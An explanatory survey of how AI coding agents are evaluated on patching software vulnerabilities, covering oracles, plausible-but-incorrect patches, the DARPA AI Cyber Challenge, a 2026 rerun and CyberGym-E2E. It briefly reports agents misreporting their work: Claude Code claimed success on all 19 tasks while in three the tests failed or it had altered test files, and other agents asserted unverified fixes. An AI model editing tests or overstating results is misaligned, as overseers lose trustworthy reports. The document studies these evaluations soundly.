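# Evaluating frontier AI models on patching software vulnerabilities

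## What a patching evaluation asks, and how it differs from detection

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owners did not intend, such as reveal a password file or run the attacker's code. A patch is a change to the source code that removes the flaw. A patching evaluation tests whether an AI model can write a patch. The evaluators give the model a vulnerable program, let it edit the code, and then check whether the vulnerability is gone and whether the program still works.

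Most security tests of AI models measure offence, meaning whether a model can find a flaw or break in through one. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in security research), Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence of what large language models can do with vulnerabilities in real software, and judged repair the least measured task. Their data also help to explain the growing interest in repair. The number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Software maintainers seem to be coping so far, since the time from report to fix has not noticeably changed, but practitioners worry about a surge of reports that maintainers could not handle.

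A CVE is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. A CWE identifies a type of weakness, such as an out-of-bounds write, where a program writes to memory outside the space it has set aside.

### From a bug to a fix

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. Each packet starts with a number giving the message's length, and the program copies that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer (a reserved stretch of memory) without checking that they fit. If a packet states a length of 200 and carries 200 bytes, the program writes 136 bytes past the end of the buffer, overwriting whatever is stored there. An attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take control of the program.

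Somebody has to find this bug before anyone can patch it. People find bugs by reading code, by using tools that scan for suspicious patterns, or by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzing works much better with a sanitizer, which is checking code that the compiler builds into the program. When the program misuses memory, the sanitizer stops it and prints a report. Without a sanitizer, the 136 stray bytes might land somewhere harmless and the program would carry on. Many benchmarks take their bugs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

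The next step is to reproduce the vulnerability, because a missing check may be harmless if an earlier function already rejects long packets. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or small program that shows the vulnerability is real by triggering it. Here, it is the packet with length 200. DARPA, the American defence research agency, calls this a "proof of vulnerability" in its AI Cyber Challenge. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from its public report.

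The PoC shows that the program fails and roughly where, but it does not identify the root cause, which is the faulty logic that makes the failure possible. In the packet program, the root cause is right beside the crash, since the missing check belongs on the line before the copy. In larger programs, it can be farther away. When Meta (2025) introduced its benchmark AutoPatchBench, it warned that a crash frequently results from something that went wrong earlier. The crash report lists the chain of functions that were running at the time, and the root cause may be in none of them.

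Then somebody writes the patch and validates it by checking that it works and hasn't broken anything. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that a good patch changes only what is necessary.

In an evaluation, an agent does this work. An agent is a model together with the software that lets it read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. The harness is the software that sets up the task, runs the agent and scores the result. Evaluators choose how many of the stages to leave to the agent, and they usually leave out the early ones. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a typical patching task as one that supplies the vulnerable code and a written description of the bug, and optionally a PoC and build and test instructions. In *SEC-bench* (2025), the agent always receives a working PoC along with the description.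 In one setting, Wei and colleagues even tell the model which functions contain the vulnerability, so it only has to write the patch.

At the other extreme, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a code repository and a description of the system and the threats it faces, but doesn't tell them what the weakness is, where it is or how many places need fixing. It is still a patching evaluation in that the result depends on the final patch, but an agent can fail before it gets as far as writing one.

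### Scoring detection

Evaluators can score detection by comparing the model's reports with a list of known vulnerabilities. A report that matches the list is a hit, a known vulnerability without a report is a miss, and a report of something harmless is a false alarm. Recall is the share of the known vulnerabilities that the model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were right. Evaluators need both numbers, because a model that flags every function in the program has perfect recall but is useless. According to *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), false alarms overload the analysts who have to read them, while misses make an unattended detector unsafe to rely on.

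Nobody has a complete list of the bugs in live software. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) therefore measures recall on a controlled set of known bugs and counts false alarms on real projects. For the same reason, Lbath and colleagues use precision to grade the correctness of systems.

The alternative is to require a PoC and run it. Wang and colleagues do this for 1,507 past vulnerabilities. They compile two versions of each program with sanitizers, one from just before the maintainers' fix and one from just after, and count a PoC only if it crashes the old version and not the new one. An input that crashes both has probably hit some other bug or shown that the fix did not work. The agents' inputs revealed that at least 17 historical patches were inadequate.

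A working PoC leaves little doubt that a bug exists, but the method has limits. Sanitizers of this kind catch memory misuse and similar errors, but they miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a web application failing to check whether a user may see a document. CyberGym's main task also involves little searching, because the agent starts with a text description of the vulnerability, including its approximate location. Easier settings add the crash report, and the easiest also adds the maintainers' fix. Only the hardest setting, which provides just the code, resembles what a layman would call finding a bug.

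### Scoring a patch

Patches are harder to evaluate. *SoK* (2025), an earlier survey of automated repair, sets three conditions for an effective patch: it fixes the given vulnerability, introduces no new bugs, and preserves the program's existing behavior. In practice, evaluators need an oracle, an automatic check or set of checks that decides whether a patch counts as a success. Le and colleagues apply four checks in sequence and run each proof of concept (PoC) ten times because some bugs appear only intermittently.

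| Check | What a pass means |
|---|---|
| Build | The patched code still compiles |
| PoC | The known triggering input no longer causes the failure |
| Regression tests (the project's existing tests) | Whatever those tests cover still works |
| Developer's test (a test the maintainers added with their own fix) | On inputs close to the bug, the program behaves as the maintainers intended |

Many evaluations run only some of these checks. In *SEC-bench*, a patch succeeds if the code compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability on the original PoC. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the PoC and the existing tests has become the main way to judge automatic repairs, probably because it needs no human and resembles what projects do with any new code.

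The packet program shows how much the choice matters. Here are four patches, each tested on the PoC, a longer packet, and an ordinary 50-byte message that the program should accept.

| Patch | Length 200 (the PoC) | Length 300 | Length 50 (valid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a length of exactly 200 | No overflow | **Overflow** | Accepted |
| Enlarge the buffer to 256 bytes | No overflow | **Overflow** | Accepted |
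| Refuse lengths above 32 | No overflow | No overflow | **Refused** |
| Refuse lengths above 64 | No overflow | No overflow | Accepted |

All four patches compile and stop the PoC, so an evaluator with only those two checks would report a success rate of 100%. Only the patch that refuses lengths above 64 passes in every column. The patch with a limit of 32 fails differently from the two above it. It makes the program secure but breaks it for anyone who sends messages of 33 to 64 bytes. Regression tests would reveal this only if one of them used a message of that size.

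A patch can pass all three columns and still be wrong. For example, a patch that rejects only lengths above 100 would pass, but a packet of length 80 would still overflow the buffer by 16 bytes. Researchers call a patch that passes the automatic checks a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch removes the vulnerability and keeps the program's intended behaviour. Every reported success rate is based on plausible patches, and the interesting question is how many of them are incorrect.

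One way to narrow the gap is to test more inputs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing to generate many crashing inputs for each bug instead of relying on the one in the report. To check behaviour, it runs the project's unit tests and also compares how the agent's version of the program and a reference version with a vetted fix handle harmless inputs, a technique called differential testing. Meta makes a similar comparison, using a debugger to examine the values inside the two programs after the patched functions return.

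Such checks can make a large difference to the score. In Meta's trial on 113 relatively simple bugs, with models from 2025 and earlier, around 60% of the bugs received a patch that compiled and stopped the PoC. Between 5% and 11% received one that also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and the differential test. Security experts then read 44 patches from one model that had passed fuzzing, and accepted 5. The differential test had passed 12 of the 44, including those 5, so it rejected most of the bad patches but still passed more than twice as many as the experts did. This is one small sample, which Meta describes as preliminary, and today's models may fail in other ways.

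Another approach is to attack a patch after it passes its checks. In *P2Patch* (2026), an automated attacker looks for a new input that triggers the same vulnerability. Across 101 CVEs, the attacker bypassed accepted patches in 41% of runs.

People also write defective patches, and human reviewers also had no complete way to check whether a patch was correct. An analysis cited in *SoK* (2025) found about 12% of security patches defective: 7% did not fully fix the vulnerability they targeted, and 5% introduced new ones.

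Oracles can also be too strict. Suppose the maintainers of the packet program had decided to cut long messages to 64 bytes and had added a test that expects the shortened message. The patch that refuses lengths above 64 would fail that test, although it fixes the vulnerability just as well. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes checks that replay inputs and tests as "complete but not sound", meaning that good patches pass but not everything that passes is good. That seems too generous when the tests encode one particular repair. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, raise the same objection to Meta's comparison of internal values, since an equally good patch may leave the program in a different state from the reference.

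Evaluators can judge patches without running the code, but none of the methods is very satisfactory. Expert review is probably the most accurate, but it is too slow for thousands of patches. Measuring how closely a patch resembles the maintainers' own is fast but often misleading, because patches that behave differently, such as "refuse above 64" and "refuse above 100", can be almost identical as text. Wei and colleagues also tried language models as judges and found them unreliable, since they missed errors and were misled by superficial similarity.

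Finally, an agent might pass without working out a fix itself, because the maintainers' fixes for old vulnerabilities are public. The model may reproduce a fix it saw in training (memorization), or the agent may find one during the test, for example on the web or in the project's history (leakage). No check on the patched program can detect either, because the copied patch may well be correct. Evaluators have to deal with these problems beforehand, for example by cutting off internet access or by inserting new vulnerabilities that have no published fix.

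### Which is harder?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue that defence is harder than offence because an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find and fix them all without breaking the software. They also call success in offence "self-certifying", since a working exploit is its own proof, whereas blocking one exploit proves little about a patch.

There is a logical asymmetry underneath. Write P for the original program and P′ for the patched one. To show that P is vulnerable it is enough to produce one input x on which the vulnerability triggers. For P′ to be correct, two statements have to hold:

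- for every input x, the vulnerability does not trigger in P′;
- for every legitimate input x, P′ does what the program was meant to do.

Testing can refute statements of this form but generally cannot prove them, because there are far too many inputs to test. Comparing P′ with a program known to be correct does not solve this problem. As Meta notes, program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

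A correct patch has to work for every input. This is a strong argument that patches are harder to check, but a weaker one that they are harder to write, because the author does not have to think about every input. For example, a single comparison with 64 before the copy covers every length, and a competent programmer can see that without running anything.

The claim that an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them compares finding one bug with auditing everything, so much of the defender's extra burden is detection. An auditor who says that no vulnerabilities remain is, like the author of a patch, making a claim about every input, and is no better placed to prove it. If both sides work on the same bug, the remaining asymmetry is that the attacker has to show one bad input while the defender has to rule all of them out.

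The argument that detection is harder than patching rests on the difficulty of search. In the benchmark that Shi and colleagues built from 920 real vulnerabilities, the median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median fix by the maintainers touches 7 lines in one file. Someone starting from nothing has to find that spot and then construct an input that reaches it. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which automated fuzzing took a median of 324 days to reveal vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. Whoever writes the patch usually starts after this work is done and already has the PoC and the crash report.

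Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery, not patch generation, is the main bottleneck. Every model they tried did better when given the PoC and crash report than when it had to find a bug and then fix it. However, they judged repairs by a fairly lenient standard, using the PoC plus functionality tests. They noticed that a small fraction of the patches that passed only added a guard at the point of the crash and left the underlying defect in place, but they still counted these as successes.

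Some evaluations value a patch more highly than a detection, but this doesn't establish which is harder. The DARPA competition awarded more points for a patch than for a proof of vulnerability. *SoK*, a study of that competition by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), explains the weights by how much developer time each saves. That is a judgement about usefulness, and a patch could be worth more points and still be easier to produce.

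Whether patching is harder than detection depends on what the agent is given and how strictly the evaluators judge the result. The same 64-byte bug can be easy or hard to repair. If the agent gets the PoC and the crash report, and the evaluators accept anything that stops a packet of length 200, even the worst patch in the table gets full marks. If the same code sits among half a million lines, the agent isn't told where to look, and the evaluators also test neighbouring lengths and valid messages, an agent that could easily have written the right comparison may never get that far.

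## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and its 2026 rerun

The AI Cyber Challenge was a competition to build software that finds and patches vulnerabilities with no human help, held from 2023 to 2025. DARPA organised it with ARPA-H, the American government's agency for health research, with support from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Forty-two teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and seven went on to the final in August 2025, which Team Atlanta won. The organisers had planted vulnerabilities in real programs, so they knew how many there were to find, and people read the patches afterwards. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by members of Team Atlanta, reports how newer commercial agents did on the same vulnerabilities, so the same tasks now have results from 2025 and 2026.

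### How the final worked

Each team submitted a "cyber reasoning system" that combined language models with fuzzers and code-analysis tools. Teams had no access to their systems during the final, which lasted roughly 143 hours. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The tasks came from open-source projects in C and Java, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark.

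Zhang and colleagues, whose systematization paper draws on the organisers' database and the teams' code, count 48 scored tasks from 24 projects. The projects range from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 tasks, the system had to search the whole project. In the other 32, it received a recent code change and had to deal with whatever vulnerability the change had exposed.

The 63 planted vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java, covered 34 types of weakness. Experts wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old vulnerabilities but making new ones so that there was no published fix for a language model to have memorized. This protection is probably good but incomplete, because the unaltered projects are public and a model might have memorized the original version of a sabotaged line.

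A PoC earned a team 1 to 2 points, and a patch earned 3 to 6. These values fell with time, and a last-minute submission earned half as much as an immediate one. Teams could also win a few points by judging whether a warning from a code scanner was genuine, and up to 7 by correctly grouping a PoC, a patch and a warning for the same vulnerability.

In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a vulnerability it had found itself, which disadvantaged teams that were good at repair but bad at search. In the final, the organisers ran each patch against the PoCs of all seven teams. This made the oracle stricter, because a patch that refuses only packets of length 200 will survive its author's PoC but may well fail against a rival's packet of length 300. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching software, reports that the organisers also checked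 the patches by hand after the competition.

Wrong submissions reduced a team's score, but not by much. If 90% of a team's submissions on a task were right, the penalty was negligible. At 50% the team lost 6% of its score for the task, and at 40% it lost 13%. The 6% penalty is surely too small to reflect how much a maintainer would mind receiving one wrong patch for every right one.

### How many vulnerabilities the teams found and patched

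Published results differ because the competition's administrator later corrected the number of planted vulnerabilities from 70 to 63. Cybersecurity Dive (August 2025) and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reported that the teams found 54 of 70 (77%) and patched 43 (61%). DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) uses the corrected total, which raises the rates to 86% found and 68% patched. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, and their breakdown of the patched cases adds up to 43, so the corrected figures are more reliable. In one place, DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities identified, which can't be right, since 43 is 80% of 54.

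The systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

The seven teams together missed 9 of the planted vulnerabilities, and found but failed to patch another 11. The organisers deliberately made some vulnerabilities easy for a fuzzer to find, such as those in the proxy program shadowsocks, because they wanted to test patching there. The same systems would have found fewer if the vulnerabilities had been better hidden, so these counts don't show that finding and patching were about equally difficult.

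Whether teams failed at finding vulnerabilities or at patching them varied by project. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, no team patched four of the vulnerabilities because no system triggered them. In POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, several teams found vulnerabilities, but none patched any of the seven. This may be partly because Team Atlanta's system, the best patcher in the final, had silently stopped working on every POI task.

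Breakdowns of this kind decided much of the final ranking, so the scores are a poor measure of how well language models repair code. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between teams to how stable their systems were. The Wireshark tasks needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another team lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code.

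### Patches that passed every check and were wrong

Outside the competition, Zhang and colleagues tested repair separately by running two patching agents on all 63 vulnerabilities. The agents were Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Team Atlanta's system. Each agent had three runs, and a vulnerability counted as patched if any run succeeded. Reviewers then read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks.

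| Agent | Patches that passed | Rejected on review | Correct, out of 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 (38%) | 33 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 (46%) | 31 |

Without the review, the evaluation would have reported success rates of 84% and 90% instead of the actual 52% and 49%. It would also have ranked the agents in the opposite order, although the difference of two vulnerabilities after review is too small to show that Claude Code was better.

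The two agents correctly patched 36 vulnerabilities between them. Most were simple cases in which the sanitizer's report directly identified the root cause and the surrounding code contained everything needed for the fix. Typical repairs added a length check before a copy, switched on a security setting in an XML parser, or deleted a planted backdoor that the organisers had labelled with the word "flag".

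The competition systems patched 16 vulnerabilities that neither agent could. They also missed 9 that at least one agent patched, which is surprising because most of the systems contained similar agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses mainly to the conditions the systems worked under. A system that had no PoC usually did not try to write a patch, and one that had dozens had to divide its time among them. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes per vulnerability, and for one Wireshark bug, compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

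Neither the systems nor the two agents repaired the remaining 11 vulnerabilities. Seven of these were in Java, and four of those seven were infinite loops. The patching software relied on crash reports and did badly without them. When a program writes outside its buffer, the sanitizer can report the line number, but a program that hangs produces very little diagnostic information. Another of the seven was a regular expression (a pattern for matching text) that takes extremely long on certain inputs. Repairing it requires working out the worst case for the pattern, which the agents could not do reliably.

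### Accuracy by team

The teams differed enormously in how many of their submitted patches were right. The counts below leave out duplicates.

| Team | Patches submitted | Correct | Testing before submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 (84%) | All its PoCs; a language model as judge |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 (79%) | Up to 15 PoCs per sanitizer |
| Theori | 63 | 20 (32%) | All its PoCs, but allowed patches without any |
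| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 14 (23%) | Up to 5 PoCs, but allowed patches without any |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 (100%) | Up to 20 PoCs; five minutes of fuzzing; a language model as judge |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 (75%) | All its PoCs, but not the project's own tests |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 (33%) | One PoC, but allowed patches without any |

Zhang and colleagues say the more accurate teams tested patches on several PoCs, fuzzed the patched program, or had a language model criticise its own failed attempts. These steps are sensible, but the table is only weak evidence that they explain the higher accuracy. Theori also tested on all its PoCs, and two thirds of its patches were wrong. The three least accurate teams were the only ones that allowed patches for suspected vulnerabilities they had not managed to trigger. Zhang and colleagues trace most of the wrong patches from Theori and Fuzzing Brain to bursts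 of submissions on one or two tasks, probably because the systems generated patches in parallel and did not remove duplicates properly. Accuracy here seems to depend at least as much on a team's willingness to risk submitting wrong patches as on its ability to repair code.

Gambling was not obviously a bad strategy under these rules. Theori submitted 20 correct patches, one more than Trail of Bits, and earned slightly more points for patches. But penalties lowered its overall score by about 16 points, which dropped it from second place to third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Shellphish took the opposite approach and waited at least an hour before submitting a patch. It submitted no wrong patches, but only 11 correct ones.

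Six of the seven teams were less accurate with patches than with PoCs. For example, 80% of Fuzzing Brain's PoCs were correct, compared with 23% of its patches. Team Atlanta submitted no incorrect PoCs. These results fit the argument that patches are harder to check than PoCs, but they are weaker evidence on whether patches are harder to write.

Kim and colleagues report Team Atlanta's result differently, as 31 of 43 vulnerabilities patched (72%). This 43 is apparently the number of vulnerabilities Team Atlanta's own system found, and it coincidentally equals the number patched by all the teams together. In the team's internal tests, the same software had patched 84 of 92 vulnerabilities (91%).

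### The rerun with agents from February 2026

Team Atlanta tested ten configurations, each pairing a model with an agent framework, the software around the model. Three of the four frameworks came from the model developers: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The fourth, GitHub's Copilot, can run models from all three companies.

| Model | Own company's framework | Copilot |
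|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Codex CLI | Yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini CLI | Yes |

Each agent received the project's code, an input that crashed the program, and the crash log, so it did not have to discover the vulnerability. After the agent wrote a patch, the harness compiled the program, ran the project's tests and replayed the crashing input. If any of these steps failed, the agent saw the error output and could try again, up to a total of three attempts. The agents ran with their default settings and no special instructions about security.

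Ten configurations, each run on 63 vulnerabilities, produced 630 patches. Team Atlanta manually reviewed all of them to identify those that were plausible but incorrect, and cross-validated 456.

The best configurations correctly patched about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities (71%) and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the 2025 study. The improvement looks real, because the comparison if anything favors the 2025 result, which combines three runs, while each 2026 configuration had only one.

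The best configurations also produced more reliable patches. About 80% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were correct, compared with 62% in 2025. For the weakest configuration, the figure was still only about 60%. Its 36 correct patches therefore imply that about 60 passed, while the best configuration's 45 imply that about 56 passed. On the checks alone, the weakest would have scored around 95% and the best around 89%. These figures are approximate, but it seems clear that evaluators could not have distinguished a good agent from a mediocre one on these tasks using only these checks.

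According to Team Atlanta, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework. The biggest difference was between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, 4.6. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 performed similarly, as did Gemini 3 Pro, though its patches were somewhat more reliable. Changing the framework usually changed the result by only a few patches. The model makers' own frameworks had no advantage, and Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both did better in Copilot.

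The ranking is weak evidence because each configuration ran only once. If all ten were equally good, each with a 64% chance of repairing any given vulnerability, luck alone would typically separate the best from the worst by about 12 patches, more than the nine Team Atlanta observed. This calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because some vulnerabilities are easy for every agent and others are hopeless for all of them. But a gap of two or three patches between frameworks could easily disappear or reverse on a second run.

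The reviewers were members of Team Atlanta. None of the ten agents was theirs, so they had no obvious reason to favour any of them. But the main result depends on where they drew the line between an imperfect patch and a wrong one, and another group might draw it elsewhere. Team Atlanta also notes that the organisers chose the vulnerabilities to cover many kinds of software and weakness, not for their difficulty. An agent that repairs 71% of them may do much worse on bugs chosen for being hard to repair.

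### What was wrong with the patches

The reviewers rejected 145 patches that had passed every automatic check. The categories below overlap, so they add up to more than 145.

| Cases | What was wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | The patch changed the program's normal behaviour | The agent correctly checked for a missing value, but then left the function early and skipped work that should still have happened |
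| 38 | It treated the symptom and left the root cause | The agent enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the calculation that was off by one |
| 28 | Its guard was too weak or incomplete | The agent compared an allocation with the data remaining, but the limit still allowed enormous allocations |
| 15 | It used an unsuitable function or type | In Wireshark, the agent relied on a packet's stated length, which the attacker controls |
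| 15 | It chose the wrong security strategy | In Log4j2, the agent permitted certain protocols for remote lookups, when the right fix was to disable the lookups |
| 4 | The reviewers disagreed | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

The most common mistake was to change the program's normal behaviour in a way that the project's own tests did not cover. Zhang and colleagues had found the same thing in 2025. In an image library, one patch stopped the crash but got the colours wrong at the edges of pictures, because the colour of a pixel there depends on its neighbours. In a program that unpacks archives, the agent should only have checked that links did not lead outside the target folder, but it also rewrote the links.

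The second group contains patches similar to the one that enlarged the 64-byte buffer to 256. Agents often suppressed the crash where it occurred. When a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) still referred to memory that the program had already released, they reset it just before the crash instead of fixing the shared function that should have set it correctly. Any other code that used the function could fail in the same way. When a program looped forever, the agents in the 2025 study tended to add a fixed maximum number of rounds, which ends the loop but leaves the faulty logic in place.

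The Wireshark mistake is harder for an outsider to spot. The program stores both the length stated in a packet and the amount of data that actually arrived. Both are numbers, and code that uses the wrong one compiles and passes its tests. Someone who knows the project knows which to trust, but many of the agents did not, even though they could search the code without limit.

Misleading evidence sometimes led the agents to patch the wrong code. The developers of Mongoose, a web server covered in the 2025 study, combine many source files into one large file before compiling. Markers in the large file made the crash report name the original files, so the agents patched those and left the code that actually ran unchanged.

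The 145 patches were for 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. On those 34, about four in ten agents, on average, produced a wrong patch that passed, while the others either patched the vulnerability correctly or visibly failed. This suggested a way to improve the results without a better model.

### Choosing among several agents' patches

Team Atlanta collected the patches from several agents for the same vulnerability, kept those that passed the automatic checks, and asked another agent, Copilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, to pick one. The team told it that the candidates had passed but might still be wrong, and gave it no other help. The team already knew which patches were correct, so it didn't need to review them again.

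The trial tested groups of 3 to 10 agents. On the vulnerabilities where at least one candidate patch was wrong, the selected patches were correct more often than those of any single agent, except in the groups of 7 and 8, where the best agent tied with the selector. Over all 63 vulnerabilities, selection matched or beat the best individual agent. Groups of three gave the best result on average. A larger group beat that result once, by one patch, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of agents.

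Matching the best agent is still useful, since a user doesn't know in advance which agent that will be. Team Atlanta says selection works because a good patch stands out next to a bad one, which may be convoluted or touch unrelated code. It may be easier to pick the best of three patches than to judge whether a single patch is correct, which would fit with the poor results Wei and colleagues had when they used language models as judges. But selection can't produce a correct patch if every candidate is wrong.

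In the competition itself, Team Atlanta's system used a simpler rule and accepted the first patch that passed the checks. Kim and colleagues explain that this tends to favor agents that work quickly but delete the vulnerable function or make it return early, because such patches often pass if a project has few tests. The team therefore put the agents in a fixed order, with the more trustworthy ones first.

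### Does the framework matter after all?

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*. They write that a system's design and the number of times it goes back over its work, "rather than model capability alone", dominate the reliability and cost of patching. They tested four designs on 19 Java vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge. The 19 include bugs in ZooKeeper, which was not among the final's 24 projects, so they are not simply a subset of the 63. The systems received a PoC, the project's tests and the change that introduced the vulnerability.

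| Design | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow, in which the model fills in one step of a set procedure | 12 | 10 |
| Single agent with purpose-built tools | 12 | 13 |
| Several specialised agents that share their notes | 13 | 8 |
| General coding agent (Claude Code) | – | 16 |

The design clearly made a difference with Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the number of patched vulnerabilities ranged from 8 to 16. It made hardly any difference with GPT-5, although that column has no general coding agent. More elaborate designs were not reliably better. The group of specialised agents was the best of the three purpose-built designs with one model and the worst with the other.

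The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. All four of Team Atlanta's frameworks are general coding agents, which let the model explore the code and run commands freely. Xu and colleagues compared one such agent with systems that restrict the model to particular steps or tools. Those restrictions may hold a model back, and without them the choice of coding agent may make little difference. Some of the researchers in the second study belong to the Fuzzing Brain team, and the fixed workflow they tested was their own, so they had no reason to favor Claude Code.

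Claude Code's freedom led it to use between about 100,000 and 370,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage) on each vulnerability it patched, while the single agent with GPT-5 usually needed fewer than 35,000. Claude Code also reported success on all 19 vulnerabilities, but in three cases the patched program failed its tests or the agent had altered the test files. For an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, it stopped after its first change without trying all the proofs of concept, whereas the group of agents with GPT-5 found a fix that worked.

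Xu and colleagues counted a patch as correct if it stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests, and did not review patches by hand. In the 2025 study, more than a third of the patches that met this standard were wrong. Claude Code led the best purpose-built system by three vulnerabilities, and a review like Team Atlanta's could widen or eliminate that lead.

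## Tests that score finding, exploiting and fixing side by side

The teams in the AI Cyber Challenge found more vulnerabilities than they patched, but breakdowns and scoring rules affected both counts. CyberGym-E2E ("end-to-end") allows a cleaner comparison because Shi and colleagues ran the same models on the same programs in two settings. In one, the agent has to find a bug, write an input that triggers it, and patch it. In the other, the agent gets the triggering input for a known bug and only has to write the patch.

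### How an old bug becomes a task

OSS-Fuzz records the day a bug stopped crashing its program. To find the fix, Shi and colleagues run a binary search over the changes the maintainers made in the day before that. At each step, they check whether the PoC still crashes a version in the middle and discard the half that can't contain the fix. They use the version just before the fix as the vulnerable program. They drop a bug if the fix's commit message is uninformative or covers unrelated changes.

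Many of these programs run on operating systems too old for today's agents, so Shi and colleagues move each one to a newer system and check that the PoC still crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one. A coding agent then finds the project's own tests and gets them running, and a human expert checks that they run and cover the code around the bug. The tests come from the fixed version of the project, so some tasks may include the developer's test for the bug.

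About half of the candidates failed the first step, which left 1,400. Rebuilding the programs cut the number to 1,200, and searching for tests cut it to about 800. The expert rejected 26% of those. Shi and colleagues describe a first release of 615 vulnerabilities from 120 projects, and the benchmark has since grown to 920 from 139. This selection may make patching look slightly easier than it is, because a bug stays in only if its fix was a clear, self-contained change in a project with working tests nearby. Bugs with messy fixes are probably harder to repair.

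### What the agents had to do

In the patch-only setting, the agent receives the PoC and the crash log, with instructions to note where the program crashes and work back to the root cause. Its patch has to compile, stop the PoC and pass the project's tests.

In the end-to-end setting, the agent has no PoC and no description of the bug, and its work goes through these stages:

1. The agent's own input must crash the vulnerable program.
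2. Its patch must stop that input from crashing the program.
3. The patched program must pass the project's tests.
4. As an extra diagnosis, the harness checks whether the patch also stops the original PoC.

A run that passes the first three stages counts as a success. Agents in CyberGym-E2E learn from the instructions that the code contains a vulnerability, that they should look for memory errors, and which program the fuzzer used to feed inputs to the project. Knowing the program limits the search to code that those inputs can reach. An auditor of unfamiliar software would not know any of this, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues are not quite right to list CyberGym-E2E as a benchmark that gives agents no information.

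Agents in both settings can run the checks as often as their budget allows, so they should rarely submit a failing patch unknowingly. But when Shi and colleagues read failed runs, they found agents claiming that their patches worked without having verified them.

### Where the runs failed

Each run had a limit of 90 minutes and, except in one case, $10. The table gives success rates in percent on the 920 tasks for models from early 2026.

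| Model | Patched, given the PoC | Triggered a crash | Triggered and patched a bug | Also stopped the original PoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0 | 47.4 | 43.8 | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 39.7 | 37.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8 | 66.3 | 62.6 | 26.2 |

A run reaches each stage only by passing the one before, so the final success rate is a product. For GPT-5.4:

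0.679 × 0.975 × 0.995 = 0.659

The first number is the share of tasks in which the agent's input crashed the program. The second is the share of those in which its patch stopped the crash, and the third is the share of those patches that passed the project's tests. Out of 920 tasks, GPT-5.4 failed about 295 at the first stage, 16 at the second and 3 at the third, so 94% of its failures came before it had anything to patch. For the other three rows, that share is between 90% and 97%.

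If triggering and patching were independent, GPT-5.4 would be expected to do both in 59% of tasks (0.679 × 0.871). It did better because it repaired 97% of the bugs it had triggered itself, compared with 87% of the bugs it was handed. Agents probably find the easier bugs, and an agent that has worked out how to reach a bug already understands much of it.

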